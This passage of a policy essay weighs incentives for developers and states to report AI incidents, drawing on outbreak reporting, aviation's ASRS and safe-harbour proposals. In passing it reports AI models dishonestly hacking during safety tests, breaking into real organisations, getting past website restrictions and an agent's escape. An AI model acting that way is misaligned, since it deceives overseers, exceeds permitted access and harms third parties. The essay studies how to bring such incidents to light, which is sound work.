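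Anthropic does not appear to have done that. It first said the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about testing and that it looked forward to working with AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). On 23 October the two published separate investigations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", which was much harsher than its first statement. AISI (2026) also examined how failures in the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as intended, contributed to the incident.

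AISI faced more work. It searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour, iTnews reported, and planned an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. No fine, lawsuit or loss of access to models is publicly known. But AISI's job is to find dangerous behaviour, so a disclosure that would embarrass a company can partly count as a success for AISI.

### Customers, investors, rivals and regulators

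Developers might also fear that a report would drive away customers or investors. No published figures link such losses to the 2026 disclosures. OpenAI's September pause did not interrupt ChatGPT or the service it sells to other software companies, so users who had not followed the news would not have noticed it. Total revenue would be a poor measure of the damage, because it can rise even as some cautious buyers leave. Contract cancellations in which customers cite an incident would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish them.

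The evidence that rivals learn from disclosures is clearer. Anthropic built tests for its own models partly from incidents that other companies had reported, including the Hugging Face hack, so OpenAI's openness helped a competitor make its products safer. Anthropic also published a full record of its own most worrying incident so that others could study it. This suggests Anthropic did not consider the commercial cost too high, at least for a record of a test that did not reveal how to build the model.

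A report can also lead a regulator to intervene. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawing a leading model from the EU could cost the developer far more than the maximum fine for not reporting. There is no public record of the Commission taking such a step in response to a developer's incident report, but it has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

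New laws can affect companies that reported nothing. The disclosures rattled policymakers and raised questions about liability and disclosure standards, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Members of Congress stepped up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the report reproduced by Lieu's office. Such a law would presumably apply to all developers, whether or not they had reported incidents. It might discourage an industry from reporting, but a single company would have less reason to stay silent, because it could not escape the law by hiding its own incidents.

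### What a state could lose

The penalties states might face for reporting are mostly hypothetical. A government that announced that a domestic company's model had broken into foreign networks would also reveal that the company could build such a model. Rival governments might then tighten export controls on chips, arguing that the technology was more dangerous than they had thought.

But staying silent does little to protect a country from controls that already exist. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022 because of the chips' military uses, not in response to a reported accident. An incident report could strengthen the case for further controls, but policymakers would weigh it alongside what they already know about Chinese models from intelligence agencies and published tests.

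Reporting an incident could also lead other countries to ban a state's AI products. In early 2025 Italy blocked the Chinese developer DeepSeek's chatbot over data protection, and Australia banned it from government devices on security grounds. Neither government was responding to an incident report from China, but these cases show that governments will exclude a foreign AI product on suspicion. An official admission of a dangerous failure would give them a stronger reason to do so.

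Protecting secrets is a stronger reason not to report. An account of how a military AI system failed could reveal where a government uses it, what it can do and how an enemy might make it fail again. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so some of the most sensitive incidents fall outside its reporting rules. Reports of civilian incidents can also expose weaknesses, such as a way an agent found to get past a government website's restrictions.

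Incident reports can also reveal a company's commercial secrets to a foreign government. A Chinese developer covered by SB 53 would have to consider that California may share its report with the US federal government, which also decides on chip exports. Under the law, officials must consider trade secrets and national security before sharing a report, but that might not reassure a foreign company or its government.

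No publicly known case tests these fears well. Britain disclosed an AI incident, and no country is known to have restricted its technology or trade in response. But the incident involved American models and a British test, and AISI found no lasting harm. A better case would be a government reporting that a model from one of its own leading companies, or one of its own military systems, had caused damage abroad. No government is publicly known to have done that.

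## Would protecting those who report work for AI?

Protecting developers who report AI incidents would probably bring in more reports, but the protection would have to be very generous for incidents that outsiders are unlikely to discover. Protecting states that report would be harder, because it would depend on other governments not punishing them, and governments have often punished countries that reported outbreaks.

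### A developer's decision

A government is better off concealing an outbreak when (1 − *p*)*S* exceeds *B* + *pF*. The same condition applies to an AI developer that has had an incident. *S* is what the developer loses to lawsuits, regulators and departing customers once others know about the incident. *B* is the loss it avoids by getting outside help early. *p* is the chance that outsiders discover a concealed incident, and *F* is the extra loss if they do, such as a fine for not reporting.

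An AI incident can be much less likely to be discovered than an outbreak. Sick people go to hospitals and cross borders, but a model that misbehaves inside a company's own network may leave traces only in that company's records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases of AI incidents contain only what someone has published or volunteered, so they would not reveal an incident the company kept to itself. An attack on another company is usually harder to hide.

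Outside help is also often less useful to an AI developer than to a country with an outbreak. Foreign doctors can save some of the country's own patients. An AI incident may mostly harm people outside the company, and the developer usually understands its model better than any government does. Help would be more useful if someone had stolen the model or if it was running on computers the developer did not control. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers quickly notify a government agency, perhaps through a 24-hour phone line, and that the agency coordinate containment if necessary.

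The table uses invented numbers, with *S* = 100 and *F* = 20. The last column gives the point below which a developer or country would choose to report if only those that reported received lighter treatment.

| Situation | *p* | *B* | Expected escape, (1 − *p*)*S* | Expected price, *B* + *pF* | Reporting pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | 0.5 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 90 |
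| AI attack on another company | 0.7 | 5 | 30 | 19 | 89 |
| AI incident inside the developer | 0.1 | 5 | 90 | 7 | 17 |

Without protection, those who could report do better by concealing in all three cases. Cutting the loss from reporting by just over a tenth would make reporting the better choice for the outbreak and for the attack on another company. For the internal incident, the cut would have to exceed 83%. To get the same result by punishing silence instead, lawmakers would have to raise the penalty *F* from 20 to more than 850.

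### A state's decision

In an outbreak, the country with the first patients is usually also the one that faces travel and trade restrictions. In an AI incident, the harm and the restrictions can fall on different countries. If a foreign company's model disables a country's hospital network, that country's government has good reason to ask for help and little reason to fear punishment. The developer's government may know more about what happened, but it has less to gain from help and may fear export controls, product bans or the loss of secrets.

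That second government's chance of being caught depends on whether victims can trace the attack. Foreign intelligence agencies might find out but keep the discovery to themselves. *F* is probably small, because no treaty requires the government to tell other countries.

Britain has offered other countries AISI's expertise, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This could raise *B* for a country with few specialists. It would do little for the United States or China, which have their own specialists and would be unlikely to invite foreign experts to examine a military system.

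### How far the comparison with outbreaks goes

Reporting an AI incident raises much the same commitment problem as reporting an outbreak. Whoever reports has information that others need, and those others then decide how to respond. A developer cannot make courts, customers and regulators promise restraint in advance, just as Uganda could not make the United States promise it.

Governments can be blamed for weak surveillance or a slow response, but they rarely create the virus, whereas an AI developer built the system that failed. It chose how to train the model, what to connect it to and how closely to watch it. A careless developer should compensate the people it harmed, and expecting to pay gives developers a reason to be careful. A good reporting system would therefore remove only some of the losses that follow an AI report.

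Restrictions can also do more good in AI than in outbreaks. If a developer runs a faulty model on its own computers, withdrawing the model can remove the hazard at once, whereas an entry ban leaves the virus circulating abroad and usually only delays its arrival. A regulator that orders a withdrawal after a report may be acting sensibly, however much the developer loses. Withdrawal cannot remove the hazard if anyone can download the model, because nobody can recall every copy.

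Rivals gain directly from a developer's report because they may win its customers and learn from its mistakes. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, warn that competition may discourage voluntary reports, since developers are already reluctant to share technical details of their models.

A reportable AI incident is also harder to recognize than an outbreak. A laboratory can confirm Ebola, but no equivalent test exists for an AI incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found that some definitions of an incident include near misses while others require actual harm. A developer may also see a danger without knowing whether it led to harm. If a model helps someone design a weapon, for example, the developer may never learn what that person did next.

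### How aviation protects people who report

Aviation separates finding the cause of an accident from deciding who should be held responsible. The international rules for accident investigation are in Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that established the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites the annex's no-blame principle, which also covers investigations of near misses. Under European rules described in *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), information collected in a major accident investigation may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims, so police and courts have to make their own inquiries.

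In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines. According to Wei and Heim, this independence and the access to information companies get in return both encourage them to take part.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) handles less serious events. It grew out of the investigation of a 1974 airline crash, which found that different parts of the industry were not sharing information, according to AOPA's *NASA ASRS reports*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, arranged for the space agency NASA to run the system, because NASA has no power over pilots or airlines. It works as follows:

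1. A pilot who has made a mistake, such as straying from an assigned altitude, sends NASA a report within ten days.
2. NASA's analysts, who include retired air traffic controllers, mechanics and pilots, read the report and may ask for more details.
3. NASA removes the pilot's identity, normally within 72 hours if it needs no further information, according to an earlier set of rules, the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*.
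4. NASA warns the industry about hazards that the reports reveal.
5. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty. Shackelford's *FAA updates aviation safety reporting program*, a law firm's summary, stresses that the finding itself stands.

The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also not have been found to have committed a violation in the previous five years. If someone reports an accident or a crime through the system, NASA passes the report to the authorities with the person's name on it.

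Lawyers have argued over the word "inadvertent". For decades the leading authority was *Ferguson v. NTSB*, a 1982 appeals court ruling, according to Rotor & Wing International. The court ruled that an act was not inadvertent if it resulted from a purposeful choice. Many AI incidents combine a deliberate decision with an unintended result. AISI's staff, for example, deliberately gave their agents internet access but did not intend them to attack anyone. Under the same test, developers could not be sure that the waiver would cover such incidents.

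### Does immunity bring in reports?

ASRS has received more than two million reports since the mid-1970s, and Wei and Heim conclude that some of its information was unavailable elsewhere. The number of reports does not show how many people would have reported without protection. But AOPA, a pilots' association, says that pilots often file to get the waiver, which suggests that protection accounts for at least some of the reports.

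American railways tried to copy the system, again with NASA running it. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. A neutral operator is evidently not enough if companies see little benefit in joining.

Evidence from elsewhere is suggestive but weaker. One study estimated that people reported 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. A bird strike is rarely the pilot's fault, so the high rate fits the idea that people report readily when they have little to fear. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits, though they may not act as they said.

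ASRS protects individuals from a regulator's penalties, but not airlines from lawsuits or lost passengers, which are closer to what an AI company fears. For example, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, and a waiver from an AI safety agency might not have prevented that lawsuit. A copy of ASRS for AI would be more useful to an engineer who had made a mistake and was afraid to admit it than to a company.

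Removing names would also work less well for AI than for aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only a few developers of the most powerful models, so a technical description could easily identify the company. Wei and Heim add that labour unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, whereas AI companies have almost no unions. They also worry that close cooperation between developers and officials could make officials too sympathetic to the industry.

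Reporting systems with penalties can also improve safety. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari on American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies took more care. A system designed only to make reporting painless might lose that benefit.

For this reason, many proposals combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, has proposed mandatory reports of certain AI incidents alongside a voluntary system. European aviation already has both, under a regulation that requires identifying details to be removed and generally protects people who report honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests a similar approach for the serious incidents that companies must report under the EU AI Act.

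A voluntary channel for AI would need a body like NASA, with the expertise to understand reports but no power to punish. Britain's AISI comes close, since it tests models but does not regulate them. Developers might still hesitate to report a failure to it if they thought it would pass the information to ministers writing new laws.

### Confidential reports and safe harbours

Developers already have some protection under California's confidentiality rule. Under the EU's code of practice, reporting a serious incident is also not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). But neither rule prevents a victim from suing over the incident itself.

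Several authors want to go further and create a safe harbour, a legal promise not to impose specified penalties on those who report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes reduced penalties or immunity for companies that discover a violation through systematic audits, disclose it promptly and correct it, with exceptions for some serious or bad-faith cases. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), which focuses on India, suggests liability protection for reports made in good faith. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to separate AI incident reports from liability in the EU and set up independent investigators.

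Outside researchers need protection for a different reason. They could face legal action for probing a company's model to find flaws. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes safe harbours for those who act in good faith and report flaws responsibly. These are easier to justify than immunity for developers, because the researchers did not create the flaws.

Fear of liability may also discourage a company from investigating. In cyber insurance, lawyers have sometimes kept the findings of technical investigations quiet to avoid creating evidence of negligence, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies may even keep fewer records for this reason. A company that does so resembles a government that avoids testing for an outbreak. A safe harbour would therefore have to protect internal investigations as well as reports, because protecting reports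 alone would not help if the company had never written down what went wrong.

### Would immunity shelter negligence?

The main objection to safe harbours is that a developer could skip an expensive safeguard, report the resulting incident and escape liability. This objection is serious because victims could lose compensation and other developers would see that carelessness had few consequences.

Lawmakers can answer part of the objection by protecting the report without protecting the conduct it describes. A court could refuse to accept the report as evidence but still hold the developer liable if the victim proved the case another way. Regulators could punish the underlying failure without punishing anyone for disclosing it.

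Such narrow protection may be too weak to change the developer's decision, because regulators who have read a report know which records to demand. In the invented example, suppose the developer would lose 100 by reporting an internal incident, or 80 if the report were kept out of court. It would still conceal the incident, because reporting is the better choice only if the loss is below 17.

Now suppose a broader safe harbour reduces that cost to 16. A negligent company that reports an incident loses 16 and gets help worth 5, for a net loss of 11. If it had concealed the incident, it would have had a one-in-ten chance of losing 120, an average loss of 12. The safe harbour therefore barely weakens the company's incentive to prevent such incidents, and other people learn about the danger.

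The same concession would be much too generous for an attack on another company. A developer that concealed such an attack would have lost 84 on average, and the safe harbour would cut this loss to 11. Aviation's exclusion of accidents also makes sense, because the authorities will usually hear about a crash anyway. An AI safe harbour could cover near misses and incidents that stay inside a company, while ordinary law would still govern harm to outsiders.

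Some incidents would still be hard to classify. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations, but some of the victims did not know until Anthropic told them. Excluding such cases from protection would preserve the victims' claims but give the next developer a reason not to report. A compromise would be to require full compensation for actual damage and waive only the additional fines.

### Making silence riskier

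A safe harbour can be less generous if concealed incidents are more likely to be discovered. If whistleblower protection raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 40%, a developer would report an internal incident as long as the loss from reporting was below 53, instead of below 17. The safe harbour would then have to remove about half of the loss from reporting, instead of five-sixths.

The EU's general whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). California's SB 53 protects certain employees who warn about catastrophic risks, but New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provision specific to AI. These protections help only if an employee knows about the incident and is willing to risk their career to report it. Even with a law against retaliation, colleagues and future employers may be unwelcoming.

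*The Law of Stop* also discusses a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place independent evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees and a right to publish. The evaluators could discover incidents that a company had missed or hidden. But the arrangement would be voluntary and contractual, so a company could decline to renew it.

Shared databases do less to expose secret incidents, though they can help researchers find patterns in known ones. By May 2024 the two main public databases held 905 and 657 entries, and neither offered any incentive to report, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). A company that has kept a failure secret therefore has little reason to submit it.

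### International proposals

*When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado) borrows from the International Health Regulations, which list a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, that countries must always report even if there is only one case. The paper's equivalent list for AI covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. It argues that any of these would call for an immediate international response, before anyone had confirmed harm, because there may be little time to intervene and nobody may be able to see the whole danger.

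The researchers applied all eight of their criteria to ten incidents. Five qualified for an international response, two for an alert, and three for neither. A case of misaligned behaviour by an autonomous agent qualified only for an alert, so it is unclear how the researchers would have classified OpenAI's September escape. The criteria cover when a country should raise the alarm, but they include no promise like Article 43's about how other countries will treat a country that does.

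In the opinion article *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, Jon Truby also draws on the Regulations, along with treaties on nuclear accidents, to argue that existing international rules already contain the components of a plan for AI emergencies. The outbreak record suggests that governments could adopt the reporting duties without gaining much protection from being punished when they report.

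The most developed international proposal for reporting AI incidents, OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, sets out 29 common criteria for describing an incident, which countries can adapt to their own laws. This would make reports easier to compare and might reduce the work of reporting in several countries. The framework does not require anyone to report or protect those who do.

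Many countries have little in place for reporting AI incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 105 records concerning serious incident reporting and found no rule in 78 of them. Only three of the rules it found set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and judged that only about a quarter had reasonably stable systems for reporting incidents and near misses. Fewer than 30% had such arrangements for notifying other countries and holding joint exercises. The assessment used public information, so it may have missed confidential channels between governments.

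Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Developers would have to be open about risks and "quick to report incidents", according to the Prime Minister's Office. The announcement describes no protections for developers that report, but these could be included in the international standards that AISI is due to propose before the next G20 meeting. Britain is pursuing the agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so it does not yet have a domestic system that others could copy.

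A G20 agreement would have the advantage of including both the United States and China. Another possible forum is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to establish in Shanghai in July 2026. But if rival groups of countries set up separate reporting systems, the governments that most need to warn each other may not belong to the same one.

### What would an Article 43 for AI say?

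An AI equivalent of Article 43 would limit how far governments could punish a country or its companies for an incident the country reported. The table lists the main provisions, adapted for AI and in some cases strengthened.

| Article 43 | Equivalent for AI | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Base measures on scientific evidence of a health risk | Base restrictions on evidence that a particular model or feature is dangerous | Experts disagree about the tests, and the developer holds much of the evidence |
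| Restrict no more than reasonably available alternatives would | Disable a feature before banning a model, and a model before banning a company | Each state chooses how much protection it considers appropriate |
| Give WHO reasons within 48 hours | Publish the reasons within 48 hours | Governments say that the reasons are secret |
| Review the measure within three months | End the measure after three months unless new evidence justifies it | Governments keep renewing it |
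| Cover health measures but not security measures | Cover security measures too | Powerful states refuse to join |

It would also need a rule on equal treatment. Suppose country A reports that a model from one of its companies used a web-browsing tool to break into the computer systems of foreign hospitals. Country B could block the tool until the company fixed it, or ban the whole model if the fault couldn't be isolated, but it couldn't ban every AI product from country A. Country B would also have to restrict any of its own companies' models that had the same fault, even though their developers had reported nothing. Otherwise the honest company would lose business to competitors whose models were just as dangerous.

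Governments would be tempted to overreact, as they are in outbreaks, and domestic rivals that would gain from a ban could lobby for it.

The exception for security would be the most serious weakness. Some governments avoided explaining their Ebola restrictions by saying these were not health measures. Almost any restriction on a powerful AI system can plausibly be called a security measure, and sometimes it will be one. A treaty that exempted such measures would protect very little, but if it covered them, governments would have to let outsiders judge their national security decisions.

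AI also has no equivalent of WHO, whose advice gives governments a standard for judging travel and trade restrictions. A new body could set such a standard for AI only if rival powers trusted its experts and let them examine the models. Even that might not be enough, since WHO's advice did not persuade the United States to lift its ban on travellers from Uganda.

Countries with leading AI companies would have more power to retaliate against restrictions than Uganda did. This might deter some restrictions, but countries that depended on American trade still banned American pork in 2009. The threat of retaliation also wouldn't protect a small country whose only AI company had reported a failure.

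A few governments could start with a narrower promise, such as not using one another's incident reports as grounds for new export controls. Even that promise would be hard to enforce, because a government could read a report, impose the controls and give a different reason.
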